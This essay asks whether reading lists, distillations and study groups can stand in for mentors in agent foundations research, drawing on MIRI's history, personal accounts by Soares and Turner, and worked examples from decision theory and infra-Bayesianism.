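# Can reading lists, distillations and study groups replace a mentor in agent foundations?

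## What does a research supervisor do that a text would have to replace?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it takes for something to hold beliefs, pursue goals, make decisions and reason about itself. Its practitioners hope the answers will help with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to its January 2024 strategy update. In most sciences, a newcomer learns research under supervision, meaning regular guidance from a more experienced researcher who knows the newcomer's work. Agent foundations has stayed small, with few people free to give that guidance, and newcomers have relied on reading lists, explanatory articles and self-run study groups. Whether these can replace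 a supervisor depends on what a supervisor does, which depends on what the research is like.

### The agent inside the world it models

A chess program is separate from the game it plays. It receives a position and returns a move, it has an exact record of every square, and no piece on the board can alter it. The program can treat the game as a function from moves to results and look for the move with the best result. A robot that manages the building containing its own computer is part of what it manages. Its decisions are events in the building. Its memory is a small part of the building, so it can't hold a complete model of the whole. Anyone who can open the computer's cabinet, including the robot, can change how the robot thinks.

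*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a man playing a video game with an agent who lives inside the environment she wants to change. Embedded agency is their name for the problem of describing the second kind of agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and able to reason about and change itself. They divide the problem into four overlapping areas. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is a fact about the world and only one action ever happens. Embedded world-models concerns how to reason well with a model much smaller than the world, so that the true world is never among the agent's hypotheses. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can keep its parts, including goal-seeking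 processes it starts by accident, from working against it.

The five-and-ten problem in decision theory illustrates the work. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten. If A is the event that it takes the ten, then P(A) is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), gives 0/0 for any consequence B.

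Demski and Garrabrant show that replacing probabilities with proofs does not help. Their agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take five I get x, and if I take ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. Let S be the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing". If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So if S were provable, it would be true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. S therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and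 takes the five.

Anyone can read this argument and much more for free. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page lists about fifty works under the four areas, in the order they come up in the article. It is a bibliography rather than a written curriculum, which is an ordered set of texts and exercises meant to take a reader to the point of doing research. The page has no exercises and no guidance on what to read first. Some of the works, such as Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, are distillations, which re-explain existing research more clearly without aiming at new results.

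### The jobs of a supervisor

Researchers in agent foundations have no failed experiments to show them when they have gone wrong. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and finds it hard even to think how an experiment would bear on this work. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, so we could learn nothing about real agents from a theory even if it were consistent. Another replied that Turing machines and information theory came from much the same sort of thinking. Whoever is right, a beginner can find the flaws in a proof by checking it carefully, but checking won't show whether the theorem matters. That takes judgement, which beginners have had little chance to acquire.

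A newcomer first needs that judgement when choosing a problem. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors for some months, has an agent foundations stream under Abram Demski. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, he talks through his current research and each scholar's interests, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. A text can suggest problems, as *Embedded Agency* does with its lists of open problems, but it cannot match them to a particular reader's strengths, and it goes out of date. Demski's page links to a statement of his current research directions and to an older one, which he describes as more thorough but more out of date.

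A supervisor also corrects errors quickly. Exercises with worked solutions can do much of this when somebody already knows the answer. A reader who is sure that the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the ten can check the solution and find the faulty step within minutes. But if the reader then changes the agent's search procedure to see what happens, there is no solution to check, and a mistake in a definition may go unnoticed through a month of further work.

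A supervisor's help in drawing out half-formed ideas is even harder to replace with a text. When a learner has a hunch but can't state it, the supervisor guesses at a formal version. The learner objects that this isn't quite it, and from the objection both of them learn what the hunch was. A book can recommend the habit of writing hunches down and trying them on the smallest possible example, but it can't respond to the learner's objections.

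Showing how an expert thinks looks more promising, provided the expert includes the working. Demski and Garrabrant do some of this. Right after the Löb argument, they admit that they "slightly cheated" by building a difference between the five and the ten into their agent, and they go on to try an agent without it. This teaches the reader something about how to distrust one's own example. It is unclear how much of an expert's skill can be written down, since part of it is tacit knowledge, which the expert has not put into words and perhaps cannot.

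Texts can warn against known dead ends, but recognising a new one takes somebody who looks at the work, and even experienced people are slow at it. MIRI began a push into more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and Nate Soares, one of its leaders, did not write that the push had "largely failed" until December 2020. A supervisor may therefore shorten the time spent on a dead end, but can't guarantee avoiding one.

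A supervisor's two remaining jobs are less intellectual. The first is to sustain the learner's effort. A weekly meeting sets a weekly deadline, while a printed timetable does nothing when the reader falls behind. The second is to vouch for the learner to funders and employers, who often cannot judge the work themselves. A text cannot do this, though the learner's own writing can do part of it. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that their background matters less than proof that they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that the selectors can read, but it also contacts their references. Scholars from all research areas who finished the winter 2023–24 programme told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles were publication record and funding, and a well-placed supervisor can help with both.

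One person need not do all seven jobs. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme assigned research strategy, helping people who were stuck, coordination and help with grant applications partly to research managers, who met most fellows every week in addition to the mentors. The Pivotal fellowship in London, which covers AI safety broadly, gives each fellow a research manager to help with scoping, obstacles and career planning. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, a funding proposal, proposes a seminar with an organiser acting as "a sort of secondary mentor". In the winter 2023–24 survey, 38% of MATS scholars named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, so a majority put something else first, though this is self-report and few of those scholars can have worked on agent foundations. A text does not have to replace everything a good programme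 offers. But the programmes have not given managers the expert's job of judging whether a problem, a definition or a hunch is any good.

### Following, extending, framing

How much of that judgement a learner needs depends on what they are meant to become competent at. Following means understanding existing results, for example being able to reproduce the Löb argument and explain why it needs an agent with enough time to search. Extending means proving new results within a given framework. One such result might describe what happens to an agent that accepts any proof about its actions and their payoffs and then takes whichever action looks better, which depends on the order in which it searches through proofs. Framing means finding the right question or framework. It took framing to see that a puzzle as simple as the five-and-ten problem was worth posing, and it would take framing to decide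 that proof search is the wrong model of choice and replace it with something better.

"Competent" therefore describes different kinds of people. Someone competent at following can teach the material or write a distillation of it. Someone competent at extending can be a useful co-author on another person's agenda. Only someone competent at framing can set an agenda or supervise others in setting theirs. Written exercises with answers suit the first kind of competence well, but they help less as the learner moves towards framing, where nobody knows the answers.

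Demski judges applicants similarly. He treats a scholar's fit with his stream as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A deep philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. An excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to understand which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting, and more mathematics courses would do little to fix that weakness in framing.

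The weakness matters more here than it would in a settled science. People often call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on problems, methods or what counts as progress. In a dialogue comparing the field with chaos theory, Alex Altair and Elizabeth consider defining a paradigm simply as a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. Agent foundations has few such methods, and Altair concedes in an essay that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. MATS warns theory applicants that on some problems "the right formalization is itself part of the work". The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar held near Prague in spring 2026, built it around what they call "frame-finding" because they think our concepts of mind, values and cognition are not yet good enough. A reading list that reliably taught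 people to follow the research would be worth having, but it would still leave the field short of what its members most want.

### How many mentors there are

MIRI had the best-known group of people who could teach framing, and in 2024 it let the group go. In its January update, MIRI had already put policy and communications ahead of research, and added that it had made no effort to enlarge the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. In June, MIRI announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team's research, or making the team an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship,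 before they chose a full separation. They called the team's work "stellar". In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research in general, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

The researchers kept working but now had to find their own funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The process that led to the closure had already taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting followed. All of this takes time that a potential supervisor could otherwise spend on students.

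The best available count of the whole field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), for which Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review lists eight names under agent foundations but doesn't estimate a headcount. It estimates the equivalent of three full-time researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for alignment built on the mathematics of learning, which includes infra-Bayesianism. It estimates one to ten people studying agents that keep their goals while modifying themselves, naming only Demski, and another one to ten working on natural abstractions, which concerns how minds form concepts. Some people appear under more than one entry, and the lists of names are not meant to be complete, but the total comes to between a dozen and thirty. By comparison, the review puts more than 500 people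 on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of existing models' behaviour.

Even fewer people are active mentors. MATS expected 100 mentors and 120 fellows across all fields for summer 2026. In its autumn 2026 theory track, only Demski's stream is described as "agent foundations"; the others cover subjects such as the theory of interpretability, provable security and AI welfare. MATS's earlier *Agent Foundations* page also listed only one mentor, Kosoy. By default, Demski offers each scholar an hour alone every week and a two-hour group meeting, so each scholar gets about ten hours of individual attention over the ten-week autumn programme. Altair's Dovetail fellowship provides another supervisor outside MATS.

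AFFINE had more mentors, but only for a month. Its call for applications listed twelve, with more to come. Demski is one of the twelve, so he appears in both counts, and several of the others work mainly on other topics. For example, Arb Research lists Steven Byrnes under brain-like AI and Elliott Thornley under the theory of AI systems that accept being shut down. By a generous count, about a dozen people mentored newcomers in agent foundations at some point in 2025 and 2026, and perhaps three or four of them offered sustained supervision.

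Demand exceeded even the seminar's larger supply. In April 2026, Bagiński and Roberts wrote in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that an "influx of applications" had led them to open a remote version. In a later funding request, AFFINE described plans for a second seminar the following January and a longer fellowship, and listed approaching more mentors as a next step.

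## How far have people got with the reading lists alone?

Since 2013, people in and around MIRI have published several reading lists for newcomers, and some of those who studied from them became researchers. Nearly everything known about how people used the lists comes from their own accounts, most of them by people who succeeded.

### What the lists ask for

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) is the oldest list, from a time when people at MIRI talked about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably help humanity. Louie Helm and a few MIRI interns chose subjects ranging from cognitive science and functional programming to mathematical logic and quantum computing. They recommended textbooks, online courses and courses at four leading universities. They had read nearly all of the textbooks but had taken only a few of the online courses. One reader found that a link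 for probability led to a course on combinatorics. Another, who had studied computer science without taking most of the computing courses on the list, doubted that the research required more than a cursory knowledge of their content.

One of Helm's colleagues explained in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophical, and that researchers would have to turn them into mathematical problems before they could solve them. The courses help with the solving, but few give any practice in framing philosophical problems mathematically. Set theory comes closest, and Helm recommends it partly as an introduction to capturing an intuition in axioms, finding what is wrong with the axioms and fixing them.

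In 2014, Soares replaced the course list with a narrower guide, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. He asked readers to learn some set theory, computability, logic and probability, then pick one research topic and study it in depth. He listed the papers on each topic roughly in reading order and warned readers where the literature was poor. For example, several technical reports did not explain their motivation well, and nobody had yet written a satisfactory account of the problems with one leading decision theory. He said he would not justify the choice of topics in the guide and referred readers to other documents for that. A diligent reader could therefore get close to the edge of the research without any practice in judging which problems matter.

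Soares never presented reading as enough. In the first version of the guide, he thought the shortest route to a job at MIRI was to study the materials, attend the nearest local group's MIRIx workshop a few times, and then show an ability to contribute at one or two workshops at MIRI itself. He also invited readers to write to him for guidance and encouragement. In a later version, the two routes were to get to know MIRI's researchers at a workshop, though places were few and the wait could be long, or to solve an open problem from MIRI's research forum and post the solution there. The second route comes closest to getting in by reading alone, but the forum was mainly for researchers who already understood one another, and Soares warned that its posts could be quite opaque.

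The guide soon became outdated. In March 2019, MIRI added a notice that it had updated the guide only lightly since 2015. It now advised programmers to apply for workshops and engineering jobs that required no knowledge of its research. For people who wanted to understand the research, it recommended *Embedded Agency*, the *Alignment Research Field Guide* and a set of exercises by Scott Garrabrant. In June 2022, MIRI added that it was hiring less and was not running its workshops. It suggested that people with further questions contact someone at Redwood Research, another organisation, or post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. Someone who started the guide in 2018, before MIRI added the first notice, was preparing for the field roughly as it stood in 2015.

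Garrabrant's exercises come closer to a written curriculum. When people asked him what mathematics to learn for agent foundations, he suggested either taking the introductory class in every subfield or learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. His *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018) sorts the theorems into topological, iterative and diagonal ones.

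Topological theorems show that a fixed point exists without finding it. If f is continuous on the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(0) > 0 and f(1) < 1, then f(x) − x is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. Iterative theorems also give a way to find the point. The function f(x) = x/2 + 1 halves the distance between any two inputs, so applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the fixed point f(2) = 2.

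Diagonal theorems depend on self-reference. Suppose every function from a set A to a set B has a name in A, and write [a] for the function whose name is a. Given any function g from B to B, let h(a) = g([a](a)). Since h is a function from A to B, it has a name, n. Then [n](n) = h(n) = g([n](n)), so [n](n) is a fixed point of g. The proof of Löb's theorem uses much the same trick to build a sentence that refers to its own provability.

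Garrabrant's *Fixed Points* sequence has about thirty exercises and some examples of how fixed point theorems are used in agent foundations. The exercises require little more than a first course in each subject they cover. Garrabrant wrote that they had no direct connection to AI safety but were useful preparation for thinking about agent foundations. One reader asked how long a decent programmer with two hours a day would take to get from basic algebra to a technical MIRI paper. Someone replied that they had been in a similar position at the beginning of the year and could now make their way through logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. If the reply is accurate, that person needed a year or less to start following a difficult paper.

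John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) asks for much more, including convex optimisation, causality, economics, biology, control theory and statistical mechanics. He recommends breadth because a problem that nobody understands will probably need tools from some other field. He also suggests keeping ten to twenty hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. Learning most of the material took him five or six years, and he doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without much better study materials. He spent four of those years at college, so he did not learn it from reading alone.

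Wentworth tells readers that they don't need to study everything on the list. He worries more that it doesn't show how important it is to play with the tools and try them on their own problems. One commenter thought the list was too long for anybody to cover in a reasonable time. The commenter advised readers to seek out established researchers as mentors, because their personal guidance would more or less make reading recommendations obsolete.

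Vanessa Kosoy used to send her reading list for the learning-theoretic agenda privately to people who asked for it. She eventually published it because she thought sharing a flawed list was better than waiting for a perfect one. It names about fifteen books on mathematics and the theory of AI, usually with the chapters that matter most, followed by research papers on reinforcement learning. She had not read all of the books from cover to cover. She also uses the list with scholars she mentors.

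These lists conflict, and a reader without a supervisor has to choose between them. Wentworth recommends skipping most introductory courses in analysis, topology and abstract algebra, while Kosoy's list includes functional analysis, advanced probability and category theory. A commenter on Wentworth's guide dismissed learning theory, the basis of Kosoy's agenda, as a field that had never produced a practically useful result, but admitted that this might be ignorance. Wentworth observes that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, usually in line with their own path into the field. Beginners therefore have to choose what kind of research they want to do before they know enough to judge it.

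### Soares's eighteen weeks

Soares is the best-documented reader of any of the lists. In August 2013 he was a programmer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics. He had won regional mathematics competitions at school and taken multivariable calculus and real analysis at university. In his own time he had learned the programming language Haskell and started on type theory and category theory. He then studied for slightly under 500 hours over eighteen weeks while keeping his job (Soares, 2014, *The mechanics of my recent productivity*). He read seven textbooks, finishing five, and wrote summaries of two MIRI papers. In December he attended a MIRI workshop. MIRI then made him a research associate, which at the time meant an unpaid collaborator, and he became a full-time researcher there in April 2014.

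He wrote *On learning difficult things* (2013) about ten weeks in, before he knew how the attempt would end, so hindsight can't have influenced it much. The hardest book was *Model Theory*, by Chang and Keisler, about the relation between formal languages and the structures they describe. He needed about three passes through each chapter. After the first, he could check every step of a proof and believed the theorems, but didn't really understand them. After the second, he understood what the theorems said but not why anybody would choose to state them. Only on the third did he see which problems they solved. A persistent reader can therefore get some sense of why results matter from a book, at least in a settled subject where the writers already know why.

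Soares spent only 30 to 50% of the time he set aside for *Model Theory* actually studying, compared with an estimated 80% normally. He also lost hours to small mistakes, usually because he had misread something or misremembered a concept from earlier in the book. Someone looking over his shoulder could have corrected these in seconds. Asking online was slow, because he first had to explain the whole context, and he felt silly asking. Someone who knew no more than he did could have done this part of a supervisor's job, as long as they made different mistakes. His main advice was to study with a friend, though he had not managed to find a study partner himself.

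A supervisor might have saved him from some larger mistakes. He began *Model Theory* with only a basic familiarity with logic, and he found a logic textbook easy when he turned to one afterwards. Two of his seven books also turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research at the time. But later readers could avoid these mistakes without a supervisor by following his 2014 guide. In it he put set theory, computation and logic near the beginning, and he asked readers interested in self-modifying agents to read only two chapters of *Model Theory*.

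He could not tell from the books whether he had learned enough. He found the weeks before the workshop particularly stressful because he feared he would know too little to be useful. MIRI had invited him for two days, with the chance to stay longer if things went well, and he did stay longer. At the workshop he could check his understanding against the other participants'.

Soares reports that in those eighteen weeks he went from being a programmer to helping Benya Fallenstein, one of MIRI's mathematicians, discover what they called Fallenstein's monster. It belongs to the study of tiling agents, which build successors that reason as they do. Ideally, such an agent could prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove the same of itself, sentence by sentence, could prove every sentence, including the false ones. The agent therefore cannot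 fully trust a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own. In one version of an earlier partial solution, each agent was mathematically weaker than the one before. Fallenstein's monster avoids this weakening, though Soares called it "hackish".

Here Soares was extending the tiling agents framework, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already set out. He helped to find a new result in it alongside someone who knew it well. About a year after his first report, he added that he had written twelve papers, nine as primary author, and had compiled MIRI's technical agenda and research guide. Putting together a technical agenda takes some framing, but by then he had worked full-time among MIRI's researchers for months, so the reading list alone can't explain how he was able to do it.

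### What Alex Turner forgot

Alex Turner had read Soares's posts when he began teaching himself mathematics in 2018, as a graduate student worried about AI. For some months he read and reviewed about one textbook a month, and he learned to write proofs and read equations fluently. Then he hurt his wrists typing up his thoughts on impact measures, which are ways of making an AI system avoid large side effects. He read fewer books after that and for a long time blamed the injury. Late in 2020 he decided the real reason was that he hadn't been retaining what he read, and he estimated that he had failed to durably remember 95% of it.

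He had already had a hint of this in early 2020, when he had to integrate x log x in an interview. This is a standard exercise in integration by parts, and he had revised calculus the previous spring, but he could not do it and failed the interview.

Turner's remedy was spaced repetition, in which software shows each flashcard again at growing intervals. He also advised people to read several textbooks at once, choose easier ones, and stop trying to finish every book. One commenter, who had used flashcards for months during a year of full-time study, disagreed about them. They had often forgotten the material on the cards but remembered what they had understood deeply.

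Turner had forgotten most of the definitions and theorems but had kept the skill of working with proofs. He also remained fluent in real analysis, which he used regularly in his research. People who study alone can therefore pick up some tacit knowledge from doing the exercises, but they may forget the explicit content unless they have a use for it. Unlike a list of textbooks, a supervisor who sets a research problem provides that use. Turner also noted that a teacher can tell a student which parts of a book are worth studying.

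His experience shows that a motivated person can learn to follow much of the necessary mathematics without a teacher, but may later forget much of it. It is weaker evidence about learning to do research alone, because he was a graduate student throughout and mainly describes learning mathematics rather than learning to choose problems.

### Researchers who came by other routes

Some of the field's most original work comes from people who did not prepare for it with a reading list. Wei Dai was one of the developers of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation, instead of making a new choice after each observation. Soares considered the theory important enough to include a series of readings on it in the research guide. Proposing a new decision theory is framing, and Dai did it outside any research institution.

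He did not do it alone, however. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai writes that his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums. He spends most of his research time commenting on other people's posts. He learns what he is missing because he wants to avoid making a stupid comment, and sometimes partial ideas from different discussions combine into a new one, as happened with updateless decision theory. People who know the subject and reply regularly do some of a supervisor's work, including raising objections that help someone work out what a hunch amounts to. Dai recommends the method but admits that he may be an extreme outlier in finding it so easy.

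Kosoy also reached framing without starting in a research group. When Daniel Filan introduced her on the podcast AXRP, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she had worked in software engineering for more than fifteen years and had begun alignment research about seven years earlier. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, she told Will Petillo that she had worked mostly on computer vision, as an algorithm engineer, team leader and R&D manager, and had also run her own startup. At first she did alignment research alone in her free time. Later MIRI supported her, and she became a research associate there. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund then allowed her to go full-time.

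Her career suggests that a person can begin this research without a supervisor and go on to set an agenda. But she had managed research and development, which few beginners have done and which presumably gave her practice in choosing which technical problems to pursue. She also compiled her reading list after developing the agenda, so her success is little evidence of what someone starting from the list could achieve.

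Garrabrant joined MIRI in 2015 and became one of its leading researchers in agent foundations. He later said he had read basically none of the books on MIRI's list, though he believed Soares had learned a lot from many of them. He still endorsed the list's approach of learning mathematics broadly and concentrating on foundations. But he advised against spending two years on the mathematics and then asking MIRI for a job, and wrote that anyone planning to do so should first talk to someone at MIRI.

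In the 2014 guide, Soares recommended an early paper in which Abram Demski showed how to assign initial probabilities to logical sentences, and explained that MIRI's own work on the problem largely followed Demski's approach. Demski was already contributing ideas that the guide's readers were supposed to learn.

The strongest evidence of framing therefore comes from people who had an audience for their ideas and, in Kosoy's case, a technical career behind them. None of their cases shows that a list can teach framing. There is better evidence that the lists can teach people to follow the research and, in Soares's case, to extend it once he could work with someone already doing so.

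### The readers nobody counted

All these people succeeded, which is largely why anyone knows how they studied. Suppose Soares were the only person to become a MIRI researcher after working through Helm's list. The success rate would be 20% if five people had studied it as hard as he did, and 0.5% if two hundred had. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people did. Even knowing the success rate would not show how much the list helped, since some readers would have become researchers anyway, as Garrabrant did without the books. Measuring the list's effect would require comparing readers with similar people who had not used it.

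Figures on how many readers finish a list are almost as hard to find. Helm wrote in 2013 that MIRI rarely heard from aspiring researchers who already knew most of the material, but he wrote this in the list itself, before anyone could have followed it. There is better evidence for the fixed point exercises, because Garrabrant encouraged readers to post their solutions as comments. LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* page shows 51 comments on the topological exercises, 12 on the iteration exercises that appeared five days later, and 2 on the closing discussion. The decline suggests that readers dropped out, but comment counts are a crude measure, since a single argument can fill a thread and someone can solve every exercise without posting.

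One reader of Wentworth's guide reported back after four years that they had studied what it recommended. They had enjoyed it and found the tools useful for modelling the world, but did not yet know whether any of it would help them improve the world. This case suggests that a list can hold someone's attention for years, but not that finishing it leads to producing research.

The successful readers may also have been unusually able. Soares was two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics, and Wentworth thinks he covered far more material at college than the vast majority of people he knew, though he isn't sure how much of the difference was ability. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* says that until recently MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. People like that may need less supervision than most, so their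 success without it is weak evidence of how an ordinary mathematics graduate would do.

They may also have had guidance that they did not think of as supervision. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews from a project at the organisation Nonlinear, covers AI safety more broadly. Most interviewees had done research as undergraduates, often on other subjects, and many said early research experience had been valuable. Somebody who has worked in a research group knows something about choosing a manageable problem and presenting a result, even if they later learn agent foundations entirely from books. The write-up warns that its sample was not random and that survivorship bias may affect its findings.

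Soares himself had help from the December workshop, and later readers found that kind of help harder to get. In *Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019 compared to in 2013?* (2019), a LessWrong user asked what would have happened to Soares if he had discovered the field six years later. As far as the user could tell, MIRI had hired no new mathematicians since mid-2017. It was also holding fewer workshops and keeping more of its research private. Someone with a background similar to Soares's replied that MIRI seemed to be "full" for now, and that they had decided to take a mathematics degree so as not to miss future research opportunities.

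The textbooks were much the same in 2019 as in 2013, so if it had become harder to get from the list to a job, the cause was probably what came after the reading: the workshops, MIRI's demand for mathematicians and access to its current work. Another reply suggested that ability was only part of the difficulty, because many people could occasionally produce relevant work but very few could do so often enough to justify employing them full-time.

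Money also affected who could try. In *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022), an aspiring researcher estimated that a newcomer would probably need enough savings to live on for three to twelve months. A newcomer who failed would have learned little that other employers wanted, whereas someone who had studied machine learning could use it in a well-paid job. The researcher argued that these risks deterred many people and delayed others. One commenter knew several people interested in agent foundations who felt adrift and found it hard to contribute. Such people rarely publish a history of their studies, so they are mostly missing from the evidence.

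According to a reply to the same post, MIRI's internships and workshops had not produced many new theorists either. The replier thought the difficulty came from the research itself, since nobody yet knew which skills or knowledge to teach. If so, most readers might have failed to become researchers even with a mentor, and a low success rate for the lists would not by itself show how much a mentor would have helped.

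## Does reading or writing a distillation make someone a researcher?

Soares warned in his guide that several of its papers explained their motivation badly. Distillations can fix that, and newcomers can write them as well as read them. For example, Dovetail's fellows write explainers, and AFFINE's participants explain topics to one another. Reading or writing distillations might help someone become a researcher, but the best-known argument for distillation doesn't address that.

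### The argument from research debt

In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compare learning a subject to research level with climbing a mountain. They think outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make the climb much easier, as staircases would. Few such texts exist, and people have come to see mediocre explanations as normal.

An author can spend time making an idea clear or leave readers to work it out. If the author spends *a* hours and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours, the total is *a* + *bN*, so saving each reader an hour saves *N* hours. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours.

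Agent foundations has far fewer readers than machine learning. According to the Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), Olah and his colleagues launched the journal *Distill* for machine learning, which was producing new methods rapidly without authoritative sources. Agent foundations has perhaps a dozen to thirty researchers. If 100 extra hours of writing save each reader five hours, the author needs twenty readers to break even, so a distillation in this field has to save each reader a lot of time or bring in new researchers.

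Olah and Carter also argue that research debt, their term for explanatory work left undone, includes ideas that researchers haven't fully digested. A good explanation often transforms an idea by giving it better notation or a better abstraction. Distilling can therefore take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, and a field can't hand the work to less skilled people. Olah and Carter think most good researchers neglect it because it would take energy away from getting results. People who want to do it have no career path and get little credit. Olah and Carter conclude that research communities should treat distilling as a role of its own, like theory or experiment.

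This argument is about what a research community needs. Two other claims are about training. The first is that reading distillations helps make the reader a researcher. The AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page comes close to this when it describes a good intellectual pipeline as one that makes it easier for newcomers to learn existing ideas and go on to discover more. The second is that writing a distillation trains the writer. Olah and Carter's argument counts partly against this, because if good distilling takes as much understanding as discovery, beginners will usually do it badly, though they may still learn from trying.

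### A coin the agent can't model

Infra-Bayesianism is a good test of both claims. The original account of the theory is very hard to read, and at least ten people have since tried to explain all or part of it.

The theory deals with non-realisability, where an agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. This is true of every embedded agent, but standard learning guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Brittany Gelb (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after h heads in n flips it should give the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. But the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen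 five heads in seven flips, so it gives another head a probability of 6/9, or two-thirds. The next eight flips are all tails, and the agent never predicts the coin well, however long it watches.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that her solution borrows from imprecise probability, which mostly decision theorists and economists study. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the agent commits to what it knows and leaves the rest open.

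Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and may shift by a rule the agent can't model. A bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, so its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A Bayesian agent considers only p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 and is 90% sure of the first. It puts the chance of heads at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, expects to gain 0.32 and bets. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the whole range as one hypothesis judges the bet by its worst case, p = 0.3, where the expected payoff is −0.4. Declining pays 0, so it declines.

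If p is really 0.7, this caution makes the agent give up an average of 0.4 per flip. In return, no rule for shifting the coin can give it an expected loss. The Bayesian agent lacks this protection. Suppose p is 0.3 whenever it bets and 0.7 whenever it only watches. While betting, it sees mostly tails and eventually stops. Then it sees mostly heads, becomes confident again and resumes betting. Every bet it makes has an expected payoff of −0.4.

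Other agents do respond to an agent's bets, though a coin that does so may seem far-fetched. In Gelb's version, a predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so betting seems to gain 5 cents on average. But Omega can predict both the true answers and the agent's, and it asks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent that allows for every way Omega might choose the question refuses to bet.

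### What an explanation leaves out

A reader of these examples can go on to the formal definition. David Matolcsi, then a MATS scholar, gives one in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). A hypothesis H is a convex set, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. If it allows 0.3 and 0.7 as the chance of heads, it also allows everything in between. Write L(π, e) for the expected loss of policy π in environment e. The regret of π under H is

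max over e in H of L(π, e) − min over π′ of [max over e in H of L(π′, e)].

The regret of a policy π is the difference between the worst that can happen to the agent under π and the worst that can happen under the safest policy. Always betting on the coin has a regret of 0.4 per flip, and always declining has none. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies whose regret under every hypothesis in the class approaches zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the future.

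One theorem is that a class of hypotheses is always learnable if, under each hypothesis, the range of possible results depends only on the current action. The agent usually repeats the action with the lowest average loss so far, and it tries the others less and less often. If one action guarantees an average loss of at most v, no adversary can keep that action's recorded average above v in the long run. The agent will therefore switch if its usual action averages a loss above v.

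A text can also explain why the full theory is more complicated than the coin example. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor), describes an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no idea how likely each is. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

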